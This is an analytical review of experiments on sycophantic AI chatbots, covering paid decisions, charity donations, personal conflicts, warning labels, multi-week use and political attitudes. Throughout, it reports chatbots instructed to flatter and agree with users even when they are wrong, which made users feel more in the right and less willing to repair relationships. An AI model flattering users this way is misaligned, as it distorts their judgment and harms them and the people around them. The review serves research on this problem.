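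The accounts also differ in how much information the assistant adds to the user's own view. Conlon and Schwardmann's assistant slants real information, so even the naive shop owners gained from its forecast. In Batista and Griffiths's mathematical argument, the sycophantic examples depend only on the user's guess, so the user learns nothing new from them. Serious damage therefore probably requires both a user who doesn't discount the assistant's agreement and an assistant whose replies contain little besides the user's own view.

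Experiments suggest that people differ greatly in how well they correct for the way information was selected. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) studied how people form beliefs when a source shares information depending on whether it matches their prior view. A substantial fraction relied on the information they saw and ignored the selection. An earlier draft (Enke, 2017) reported that some participants corrected for it fully, while many others stated exactly the beliefs that complete neglect would produce. An average result could therefore hide the difference between people who correct well and people who don't correct at all.

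*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warning people about sycophancy reduces its influence on them. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". They trusted the chatbot less and thought it less objective than people who saw no banner, by 0.11 to 0.18 SD. They also felt 0.08 SD less in the right about the conflict, but this difference was not statistically significant.

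This result is some evidence against the discounting account. If participants had already expected the flattery and subtracted it, the warning should have changed little, but it lowered their trust. They seem to have learned something about the chatbot without applying it to their own case. However, the estimate is imprecise and is compatible with a reduction of up to 0.19 SD in how right people felt. The warning also didn't tell participants how much the chatbot might flatter them, which they would need to know to subtract the flattery.

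## Paid choices with and without an agreeable chatbot

In theory, whether a sycophantic chatbot pushes people further towards what they already favoured depends on how much information it supplies and how well people discount its slant. Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether it does in an online experiment with 1,510 US adults recruited on Prolific in March 2026. The sample resembled the adult population in sex and race but was somewhat younger and much better educated.

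Each participant faced ten decision problems, drawn at random from 30 that another research team had assembled for an earlier study. Using an existing list kept the researchers from choosing problems that suited their hypothesis. The problems ranged from estimating a tax bill to dividing money with a stranger, and seven of the 30 had a correct answer. In 24 of them, the choice could change the participant's or someone else's pay, and the other six were hypothetical.

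### One decision from start to finish

One task is a version of the dictator game, a standard test of generosity. A participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a randomly chosen stranger. The stranger receives double what she sends, but there is a 10% chance that the money is lost. After answering two comprehension questions, she clicks a button to show whether she is leaning towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount".

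She is then randomly assigned to make her decision immediately, talk to the default chatbot first, or talk to the more sycophantic one first. Over ten tasks, every participant experiences each condition three or four times. The chat opens with a prefilled message that describes the game and states her leaning, which she can edit before sending. The chatbot receives no information about the task beyond her messages. The chat lasts two and a half to four minutes.

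She then sets a slider to the amount she wants to send, rates how certain she is, and guesses what other participants chose. At the end of the study, the computer picks one of her tasks and carries out her decision, so a real stranger may receive the money.

### What the chats changed

People who lean towards sending a lot end up sending more, on average, than people who lean towards sending little. Conlon and Schwardmann measured how a chat changed this gap. Without a chat, the gap averaged 1.03 SD across the 30 tasks. The chats had these effects, compared with no chat:

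| | Default chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of people leaning towards the higher option | −0.11 SD | −0.01 SD |
| Choices of people leaning towards the lower option | +0.10 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Gap between the two groups | −0.22 SD | −0.03 SD (not significant) |
| Size of errors on tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 SD | −0.04 to −0.10 SD |

If the amounts sent in the dictator game had a standard deviation of $1, an effect of average size would mean that people inclined to be generous sent 11 cents less after talking to the default chatbot, and the others sent 10 cents more. The gap between the groups would shrink from $1.03 to $0.81. Choices converged even though the default chatbot mostly argued for the user's side.

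The estimate pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks and was significant at the lenient 10% level in ten of them. Only one task, saying how much to pay for two bags of coffee, showed divergence at that level. Chance alone would produce about three significant results among 30 tasks, so ten is well above what we'd expect, but the single coffee result means little.

Part of the average effect may be an artefact, because three tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating or defecting. Someone already leaning towards one of two options can't move further in that direction, so anything that makes choices more erratic will bring the groups' choices closer together. When the researchers replaced these choices with participants' stated certainty about them, the effect fell from 0.21 SD (in the analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks) to 0.13 SD, which was still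 clearly different from zero.

The researchers also found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, complex and simple ones, or those with and without a correct answer. But this doesn't show that choices converged in every category. The estimate for moral tasks was −0.07 SD, give or take 0.14, so the default chatbot may have pushed moral choices slightly apart.

Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of the convergence. The two chatbots differed only in one sentence of their instructions, so this is good evidence that agreement affects choices. But with the more sycophantic chatbot, people's choices ended up about as far apart as with no chat. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to +0.04 SD, which rules out a large divergence but not a small one. The extra sycophancy removed all of the convergence with GPT-5.2, but only about half with the older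 GPT-4o.

The accuracy results matter more for judging decision quality. The default chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 SD, a small but significant improvement. The estimated reduction for the more sycophantic chatbot was 0.10 SD in a simple comparison. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it fell to 0.04 SD and was no longer significant. The difference between the two chatbots was not significant at the 5% level in either analysis, although it came fairly close in the adjusted one (p = 0.09). The extra sycophancy may have made people somewhat less accurate, but the experiment doesn't clearly show that it did.

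### What experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the result. About 85% correctly expected the default chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82% predicted that choices would diverge if it was. The second figure was similar for senior and junior researchers and across fields.

Some experts predicted convergence, but nearly three quarters of them seem to have expected it for the wrong reason. They thought more sycophancy would backfire, for example by making people suspicious, and so increase convergence. In the experiment, more sycophancy reduced convergence.

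The survey shows that the result wasn't obvious in advance. But it probably overstates how wrong experts would otherwise have been, because respondents read a definition of sycophancy and were asked about it just before making their prediction. This may have led them to think about the chatbot's flattery more than its information. The experts' errors were also modest. The 110 who went on to make predictions for individual tasks on average forecast a divergence of only 0.08 SD.

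### When convergence is an improvement

The tax task has only one right answer, so two people who start with opposite guesses should converge. In the dictator game, which has no single right answer, a participant inclined to be generous may be well off, while one inclined to keep the money may be behind on rent. Both leanings may then suit their circumstances, and a chatbot that moves the two participants towards each other could make both choices worse.

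One published conversation illustrates the difficulty. In the public goods game, three people each have $3 and can contribute to a shared fund, which grows by 20% and is then split equally. One participant was leaning towards contributing little. The default chatbot correctly calculated that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the giver, and suggested a moderate contribution as a compromise. The participant gave $1.61. Whether this was a better decision than giving nothing depends on how much the participant cared about the other two.

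People's choices can also converge because they defer to the same adviser. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Two analysts with opposite habits would usually have agreed if the coin flips had made their agents favour the same option.

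Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that current AI advice "tends to improve rather than harm judgment". The accuracy gains support this for the seven tasks with correct answers. The argument for the other 23 is indirect. Convergence was about as large in those tasks, so the chatbot may have helped in the same way, such as by mentioning something people had overlooked. This is plausible, but the choices alone can't confirm it.

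### Why choices converged

According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the default chatbot supplied enough useful information to outweigh its slant. The improvement in accuracy and the transcripts both fit this explanation. Each additional checkable claim by the default chatbot was associated with 0.09 SD less divergence. In tasks with a correct answer, conversations in which it mentioned a number close to that answer had 0.60 SD less divergence than others. People's guesses about what other participants would choose also converged, which suggests that they treated the chats as informative about others.

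Participants also became more certain that they had made the best decision, which the researchers take as a sign that they found the chats informative. The increase is weak evidence of that, because in the tasks without a correct answer, certainty rose even more with the more sycophantic chatbot.

The chatbot's arguments are harder to reconcile with convergence. Each additional argument for the user's side was associated with 0.32 SD more divergence, and each argument against it with 0.24 SD less. Most of the default chatbot's arguments supported the user, so if these associations were causal, its arguments should have pushed people apart and something else in the conversations must have pulled them together. That could be facts and calculations, or users discounting the support they expected to hear. But these correlations may exaggerate the effect of supporting arguments, because someone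 with a strong leaning may draw more of them out of the chatbot and would have made a more extreme choice anyway.

The researchers tested several other explanations:

- **Erratic choices.** If chatting had merely made people's answers more random, accuracy should not have improved.
- **Backfiring flattery.** This would have produced more convergence with the more sycophantic chatbot, not less.
- **Contrast between chatbots.** The default chatbot might have seemed critical only to people who had already met the more sycophantic one. But choices converged significantly in the first five tasks as well as the last five, with no clear trend.
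- **Agreement as a way of winning trust.** People might accept unwelcome information more readily from an adviser who also supports them. In the transcripts, however, facts and opposing arguments were not associated with more convergence when the chatbot also gave more support.
- **Extra time to think.** Longer chats and slower decisions did not go with more convergence, and neither did chats in which the chatbot asked more questions.

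The evidence on thinking time is less convincing than the rest. The chats varied little in length, from two and a half to four minutes, and people in the control condition went straight to their decision. A group that spent three minutes writing about the choice without a chatbot would have shown how much of the benefit came from the chatbot.

### Would the result hold outside the experiment?

In one task, people chose how many hours to spend training each of two imaginary racehorses, and few people have strong views about that. A few facts might easily change their minds, whereas they might use a chatbot to defend a long-held view about their career. Conlon and Schwardmann reply that their tasks cover many standard economic decisions and that most experts expected divergence in these tasks. But the experts could have been wrong about these tasks and right about more personal ones. A better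 reply is that people's leanings strongly predicted their choices, which shows that the leanings were not arbitrary. The researchers accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions tied to people's identity.

The chats were also short. About 87% ended before the four-minute limit, which suggests that most people had said what they wanted to, although people paid a fixed fee for a study have a reason to finish quickly. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to reply briefly and told it that the user was in a study, and either might have made it less sycophantic than usual. When they regenerated its opening replies, leaving out one instruction at a time, the share of supporting considerations fell only from 64% to 62% in both cases. These checks make the chatbot a more believable stand-in for ordinary ones, but they can't show what happens when someone discusses the same question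 with a chatbot every day for a month.

The stakes were also low. Most tasks paid about $3, and only one of the ten counted toward payment. Conlon and Schwardmann have no direct reply to this objection, and it isn't clear whether higher stakes would strengthen or weaken the result. The shop owner deciding on a loan has more reason to examine the advice carefully, but also to want reassurance.

The prefilled opening message could matter too, since participants edited it in only 14% of chats. It stated which answer the user favoured, which gave the chatbot every opportunity to be sycophantic, but it also described the problem fairly. If the shop owner wrote her own message, she might praise her plan and leave out last year's losses, and then even a candid assistant would have too little information to correct her. An analysis of the chatbot's first responses to the standard messages comes closest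 to addressing this. Tasks in which those responses were more one-sided showed less convergence, so differences in what participants typed don't explain the link between sycophancy and choices. But the analysis doesn't show what would have happened if people had described the problems themselves.

### Did people want more agreement?

A company could still make its chatbot more sycophantic if users preferred it that way. After each chat, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it had been on a five-point scale and said whether they wanted the same chatbot again. For a random 1% of participants, one of these answers determined which chatbot they got later, so they had some reason to answer honestly.

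Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was significant only at the 10% level. These effects are tiny. By comparison, participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want a chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than GPT-4o.

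Participants showed no demand for extra sycophancy in this setting, but that doesn't mean people dislike being agreed with. The default chatbot already took their side most of the time, and no participant used a candid one. People may also want useful advice when working out a tax bill but comfort after an argument with a friend.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether people seek advice mainly on the questions where sycophancy distorts their choices most, which could happen even if users don't prefer more sycophancy. Before each decision, participants said whether they would rather chat about that task or a later one. Convergence with the default chatbot was almost identical whether or not people had wanted the chat (0.20 SD in both cases). People were more likely to want help with complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less likely to want it with moral tasks. The researchers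 also found no trend towards greater sycophancy in models released since 2024.

### Splitting a prize with a charity

A second experiment compared an AI adviser with a human one. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered online participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before answering, some participants discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT acting as a default assistant, some discussed it with another participant, and some received no advice.

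The AI affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Both very rarely challenged the plan openly. Participants rated the AI more than 0.9 SD higher on rationality and trustworthiness and found its advice more convincing. They also noticed that it was more sycophantic. But the AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and gave more facts and reasons, so we can't attribute its higher ratings to agreement.

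Average donations did not differ significantly:

| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Human | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

One possible reason is that the AI and human advisers recommended similar amounts. When they named a figure, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. The AI seems to have adapted to the people it was talking to, because when the researchers asked it directly how it would split the prize, it gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 attempts.

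A non-significant difference could mean that advice had no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. To help distinguish these possibilities, Maier and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. The hypotheses here were that there is no difference and that there is a difference of unknown size. The factors favoured no difference in all three comparisons: 5.2 for AI versus human advice, 5.9 for human advice versus no advice, and 2.4 for AI advice versus no advice. If someone initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely, a factor of 5.2 would raise their probability of no difference from 50% to 84%, and a factor of 2.4 would raise it to about 70%.

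These Bayes factors depend on the effect sizes assumed under the alternative hypothesis. The researchers used a common default, which gives a 50% chance that the true effect is larger than 0.7 SD, or about £17 here. That would be a huge effect for a chat of about four minutes, so the data could easily favour no difference over this alternative and still be compatible with a modest effect. If the assumed effects are instead around 0.2 SD, the Bayes factor for the comparison between AI advice and no advice falls from 2.4 to roughly 0.8, which favours neither hypothesis. The published results imply a 95% confidence interval for that comparison from about £10 less with AI advice to £1 more. The Bayes factors are therefore reasonable evidence against a large effect on average donations, but AI advice could still have reduced them by a tenth or more. The Bayesian analysis was also not preregistered.

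Comparing averages can also miss the effect that sycophancy is most likely to have. If an agreeable adviser made generous people give £10 more and reluctant people give £10 less, the average might not change. Averages can hide convergence too. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the default chatbot moved the two groups by almost equal amounts in opposite directions, so comparing overall averages would have shown almost no effect. Maier and colleagues could not test whether advice changed the gap between people with different initial preferences, because they did not ask the no-advice group for an initial preference.

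Another weakness of the comparison with human advice is that only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human. The donation results were the same when the researchers looked only at those who did.

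## Advice about personal conflicts and relationships

An AI's agreement may influence people more in personal matters, such as arguments with friends and relatives, than in the small paid choices in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Cheng and colleagues studied such arguments in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Two used scripted replies to somebody else's quarrel, and in the third, participants chatted live about a conflict from their own lives.

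### One conversation about a real quarrel

For the live chat, the researchers described four kinds of dispute, such as leaving someone out or getting involved in someone else's business, and kept only recruits who had experienced something very similar. This excluded 881 of the 1,713 recruits. The researchers chose ambiguous disputes with fairly low stakes, partly so that participants could plausibly change their minds and partly to avoid distressing them.

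Each participant then had an eight-round conversation with an assistant that either took their side or found them at fault. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 7 how right their behaviour had been. They also rated whether they should apologize, do something to make the situation better, and change something about themselves. The average of these three ratings measured their willingness to repair the relationship.

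The table gives the differences between people who received sycophantic replies and people who received critical ones, in points on roughly seven-point scales. All the differences were statistically significant.

| | Scripted replies, tone varied (804 people) | Scripted replies, stated source varied (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
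| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The confidence intervals for the live chat imply that the difference was roughly 0.6 SD for feeling in the right and 0.25 SD for willingness to repair. These are large effects for one short conversation, especially the first. (Cheng and colleagues also describe the first as a 25% increase, but that figure depends on how they numbered the scale. If the same seven answers had run from 0 to 6, it would have been about 33%.)

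The effects were larger in the scripted experiments, probably because participants knew only what they had just read about the quarrel. People discussing their own quarrels have usually thought about them already.

In the first scripted experiment, a friendlier tone made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but it slightly affected trust. Sycophantic replies increased people's trust in the adviser's integrity when the tone was neutral, but hardly did so when it was friendly. This result only just reached statistical significance, though it fits Sun and Wang's finding that agreement and compliments together can seem fake.

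In the second, people trusted the reply more and rated it higher when they thought a human had written it, but it influenced their judgment of the quarrel about equally either way.

In the scripted experiments, participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read a sycophantic one. Writing a message is closer to actual behaviour than giving a rating, because participants had to choose their own words. But the analysis was exploratory, and participants were writing as somebody else to a person who would never read the message.

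One possible reason for the difference is that the sycophantic assistant rarely mentioned the other side. In the live chats, fewer than 10% of its replies encouraged the user to consider the other person's perspective, while the critical assistant's replies did so much more often. But an assistant told to argue that the user was wrong will naturally bring up the other person, so this gap may be due more to the critical assistant's instructions than to sycophancy.

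### How much of the effect comes from agreement?

In the live chat, people who talked to the critical assistant rated their own behaviour at about 4.2 on average, and people who talked to the sycophantic one rated theirs at about 5.2. The experiment had no third group, so we can't tell how much of this gap came from agreement and how much from criticism. If people would have rated themselves 5.0 without any conversation, agreement added 0.2 points and criticism took away 0.8. If they would have rated themselves 4.4, agreement added 0.8 and criticism took away 0.2. The worry that people would read neutral replies as approval is a reason to be careful with a neutral assistant, but it doesn't explain why there was no group without a chat.

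In a later follow-up to their three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,099 people discuss conflict scenarios with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one. After one conversation, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The neutral chatbot in the main study drafted each reply and was then prompted to remove any validating language, which should have reduced the problem of implied approval.

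The two results are compatible, because a person can feel in the right without blaming someone else. But the follow-up suggests that a good part of the gap in Cheng's live chats may have come from the critical assistant talking people out of their position.

It is also unclear which assistant helped people judge better. In the scripted cases, a forum had decided that the poster was wrong, and sycophantic replies moved people away from that verdict. But nobody had judged the real conflicts. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and for them an assistant that insisted they were at fault was the harmful one. For example, if a woman stopped lending money to a brother who never paid it back, an apology from her isn't obviously an improvement.

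In the live chat, the researchers also measured intentions and didn't check whether participants later apologized. A follow-up would have been difficult to interpret because the researchers told everyone at the end that they had assigned the chatbot's stance in advance. Telling participants was the right thing to do, but it probably weakened any lasting effect.

Stanford University (2026) reports that participants rated the sycophantic and critical assistants as equally objective, and takes this as a sign that they couldn't tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. A simpler explanation is that neither assistant was objective. Each one's verdict was fixed before the user typed anything, so a perceptive user would rate them about equally.

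In the second scripted experiment, sycophantic replies had more influence on people who considered the adviser more objective. Flattery may therefore be more persuasive when the adviser seems neutral. But the researchers did not randomize how objective the adviser seemed, and people may also call an adviser objective because it has convinced them.

### Is Reddit a fair standard?

Before running the experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared 11 AI models with human advisers. The models sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts in which the Reddit forum had blamed the poster. The human rate for these posts is 0% because the researchers selected them on that basis. They also used 3,027 general requests for advice that Reddit users and professional columnists had answered. Among answers that took a clear position, the humans endorsed what the person had done or planned 39% of the time, and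 the models did so much more often. Excluding answers with no clear position left a median of 885 answers per model.

Maier and colleagues object that Reddit is unusually argumentative. If its users are harsher than the people we normally ask for advice, an AI model could look sycophantic next to them while being no more agreeable than a typical friend. In a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University similarly noted that people are often sycophantic too, and that online comments may not capture how they behave face to face (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

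Cheng and colleagues argue in their published response, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that the right human standard depends on the AI's role. An editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider should agree with us at different rates, and many users treat one chatbot as all three. They chose judges with no stake in the conflict because people often expect AI to be a neutral outsider. They also repeated the comparison with paid online workers instead of Reddit users and reached the same conclusion. They leave open whether close friends would agree with us more or less than strangers.

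Maier and colleagues' charity experiment suggests that both sides are partly right. The human advisers' responses were far from the uniform disapproval in the forum posts, but the advisers affirmed people's plans only about half as often as the AI did. So AI does seem more agreeable than a typical stranger, at least about how much to give to charity. We still don't know how it compares with a sister or a close friend.

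This dispute affects the claim that AI is more sycophantic than people, but it matters less for the experiments. The scripted experiments are affected to some extent, because they took both the verdict and the critical arguments from Reddit, but the live chats did not use Reddit.

### Do warning labels help?

If agreeable advice distorts people's view of a quarrel, one simple remedy would be to warn them. In their warning-label experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 2,800 people and compared three banners with no banner. The first banner said only that the chatbot was an AI and not human. The second was the warning about agreement described earlier, and the third added that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

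The plain AI label, which recent legislative proposals have focused on, changed nothing that the researchers measured. Besides lowering trust, the two stronger warnings made people less inclined to use the chatbot again, by 0.15 SD for the second banner and 0.11 SD for the third. The effects on how people saw the conflict were smaller:

| Banner | Feeling in the right (SD, with 95% confidence interval) | Willingness to repair (SD, with 95% confidence interval) |
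|---|---|---|
| Says it is an AI | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) |
| Warns about agreement | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) |
| Warns about agreement and its harms | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

None of these effects is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the labels don't work. The researchers had decided in advance to conclude that a label had no meaningful effect only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 SD or more. The first and third banners met this standard for willingness to repair, but neither of the stronger warnings met it for feeling in the right. The paper's title, which states that labels do not shift the chatbot's influence, is therefore a little too strong.

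Still, even the most favourable estimate in the table suggests that a label would solve only part of the problem. In Cheng's live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic assistant felt more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, by about 0.6 SD. A reduction of 0.20 SD, the largest in the table, would close about a third of that gap.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons why a warning might change people's opinion of a chatbot but not of themselves. The warnings did not make people feel any less understood or cared for, and feeling that way may be what persuades them. People also tend to believe that a bias affects others more than it affects them. The experiment wasn't designed to test these explanations. It also had no group that used a less agreeable chatbot, so it measured how much the warnings changed the chatbot's influence but not how large that influence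 was.

### Weeks of advice

A single chat might matter little if a friend later corrects the chatbot's view of a quarrel, but people who get used to being agreed with may stop asking friends. Ibrahim and colleagues investigated this in five preregistered studies, all using GPT-4o.

In one study, 228 people said what kinds of support they wanted from an AI and from someone close to them. They wanted emotional support and recognition much more from the person, and wanted practical information about equally from both. In a second study, 391 people discussed a problem of their own with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one 0.54 SD higher for emotional support and 0.73 SD higher for recognition, but no better for information. The sycophantic chatbot was therefore better at providing the kinds of support that people in the first study wanted mainly from someone close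 to them.

In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally turn to about their problem. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, they expected to need more effort to make this person understand them (0.18 SD more than after the neutral one). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD).

The three-week experiment tested whether these effects last. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations, each with at least seven exchanges, and the chatbot remembered nothing from one to the next. The researchers picked topics in which the user had done or was considering something of doubtful wisdom, so that automatic approval could do some damage. The results below compare the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one:

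| Outcome | Effect of the sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot as advisers | 0.19 SD weaker |
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | 0.20 SD lower (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |
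| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference |

The first two effects are small, but both were significant after the researchers corrected for comparing several groups. The result for social satisfaction is more tentative because the researchers had listed it in advance as exploratory. People with the sycophantic chatbot also said more often that they intended to act on its advice. According to an analysis of the conversations, that advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice.

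Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because people began to compare others with the chatbot. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot. With the sycophantic chatbot, the difference was only 0.13 points, and this smaller difference statistically accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't randomize how understood people felt. For example, someone having a bad month with her friends might report both a smaller difference and less satisfaction.

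The sycophantic chatbot did worse than the neutral one on both social satisfaction and the preference for human advisers. The researchers measured these during the three weeks, but people with no chatbot completed only the first and last surveys, so the study doesn't show whether people would have been better off without either chatbot. The preference for human advice weakened early and then stayed about the same, so three weeks of data give no reason to expect people to turn steadily away from friends and family.

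An experiment at Google DeepMind suggests that even ordinary AI advice might affect how comfortable people feel asking each other for advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had either no information about them, a memory of their earlier conversations, or a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in. People in the first two groups became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, while those in the questionnaire group stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts.

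The researchers varied how much the chatbot knew, not how agreeable it was, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about sycophancy. Every participant used a chatbot, so the decline might have happened without one, for instance because five days of thinking about difficult relationships made people warier of asking for help. The difference between the groups is better evidence because it comes from random assignment, but the researchers can only guess at its cause. They suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and less like a replacement for a friend.

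### Which style people choose

In the last of their five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people each describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, in random order and without labels. The challenging chatbot had instructions to point out flaws in the user's reasoning. When asked which chatbot they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

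People who chose the agreeable adviser were more likely to say that their favourite understood them best, and less likely than those who chose the challenging one to say that it gave the most objective advice. The three groups were about equally likely to say that their favourite gave the most useful advice. This suggests that many people chose the agreeable adviser because they wanted something other than good advice from the conversation, not because they mistook agreement for good advice.

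This differs from Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which people were slightly less keen to return to the more sycophantic chatbot. One likely reason is that the later study covered more personal topics. Conlon and Schwardmann also offered no neutral or challenging chatbot. In the later study, 45.4% of people preferred a neutral or challenging chatbot even for personal matters, so companies have users with different preferences.

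People chose after only three exchanges with each chatbot, before they could have learned whether the advice was good. Their choice shows what they like at first, and their preferences might change if flattering advice turned out badly a few times.

### Acting on the advice

Most of these outcomes are feelings and intentions, so it matters whether people do what a chatbot suggests. Luettgau and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, followed 2,302 people from a representative British sample for two to three weeks after a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most participants discussed their health, career or relationships, while the control group discussed hobbies.

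About three quarters of those who discussed a personal matter reported following the advice, but so did 59.5% of the hobby group, who received advice about their hobbies. People followed advice about relationships about as often as advice about health (70.5% and 73.0%). They were no more cautious when the stakes were high, and 62% of those who considered their problem very severe said they had followed the advice.

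People who said right after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report later that they had. This makes the intentions stated in the conflict experiments somewhat more informative about what people would do, although advice to join a gym is easier to follow than advice to apologize to an estranged brother. Participants also reported their own behavior, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

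Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference was close to zero, with a likely range from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher on the researchers' combined scale. In both groups, people who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who hadn't. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better a few weeks later.

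Luettgau and colleagues varied how cautious the chatbot was, how specific its suggestions were, and whether it had personal information about the user. Only the personal information made people more likely to follow the advice, raising the share who did so from 73.6% to 77.7%. They did not vary agreeableness, so we can't tell from the trial whether a franker chatbot would have helped people more.

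The researchers had a model score each conversation for sycophancy afterwards. The overall score did not predict whether people followed the advice. In an exploratory analysis of the score's parts, people whose chatbot had flattered them more were more likely to follow its advice. The flattery may not have caused this, since people who seek approval may draw more compliments from a chatbot and also be more willing to follow its advice.

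## Confidence and calibration after agreeable advice

In Cheng's live chats, people felt more in the right after talking to the sycophantic assistant. Nobody knew which of them actually were, so the chats can't be used to measure overconfidence, which requires questions with known answers.

### How to score confidence

The simplest measure is the confidence gap, which is a person's average confidence minus the share of her answers that are right. Suppose someone answers 100 questions, says she is 60% sure of each, and gets 60 right, so her gap is zero. After talking to a chatbot, she gets 62 right but says she is 80% sure of each. Her accuracy has improved by 2 points, but her gap has grown to 18 points. She is slightly better off if she only has to pick answers, but if she also has to decide how much money to stake on each one, she will now stake too much.

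The Brier score combines accuracy and confidence in one number:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Confidence runs from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score of the person in the example rises from 0.24 to 0.268, so by this measure the chatbot made her worse. When someone states the same confidence every time, the score equals *a*(1 − *a*) plus the square of the gap between that confidence and *a*, where *a* is the share of right answers. Her better accuracy lowered the score by 0.004, but her larger gap raised it by 0.032.

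A person with no confidence gap may still not know which of her answers are shaky. Discrimination measures whether she does, as her average confidence on right answers minus her average confidence on wrong ones. Suppose Ana and Ben each get six out of ten multiple-choice questions right. Ana is 60% confident in every answer, so her discrimination is zero. Ben is 80% confident on five questions and gets four of them right, and 40% confident on the other five and gets two right. He averages 67% on his right answers and 50% on his wrong ones, so his discrimination is about 17 percentage points. Neither has a confidence gap, but Ben has a better Brier score (0.20 versus Ana's 0.24) and knows which answers to double-check. If an assistant told him that all ten answers were excellent and he became 90% sure of each, he would no longer know which ones to double-check.

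### Political conversations

The best-known experiments on agreeableness and certainty are about politics. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three of them with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the designs:

| | Participants | Topics | Models | Chatbots |
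|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 1,083 | Gun control | GPT-4o | Agreeable, default, disagreeing, and a control that talked about cats and dogs |
| Experiment 2 | 1,019 | Abortion, immigration, universal healthcare | GPT-5 | Same as in experiment 1 |
| Experiment 3 | 1,183 | Political issues | GPT-5, Claude, Gemini | Agreeable and disagreeing, each with or without facts; no default |

The agreeable chatbot had instructions to validate the user's perspective, and the disagreeing one had instructions to question it and open the user up to other views. Participants rated their attitude and certainty before and after a short chat.

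*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the pet conversation, the agreeable chatbot raised attitude extremity (how far a view is from the middle of the scale) by 2.68 percentage points, while the disagreeing chatbot lowered it by 2.28 points. The agreeable chatbot also raised certainty by 4.04 points. These effects are small, and nearly half of the 5-point difference in extremity between the two chatbots came from the disagreeing chatbot making views less extreme.

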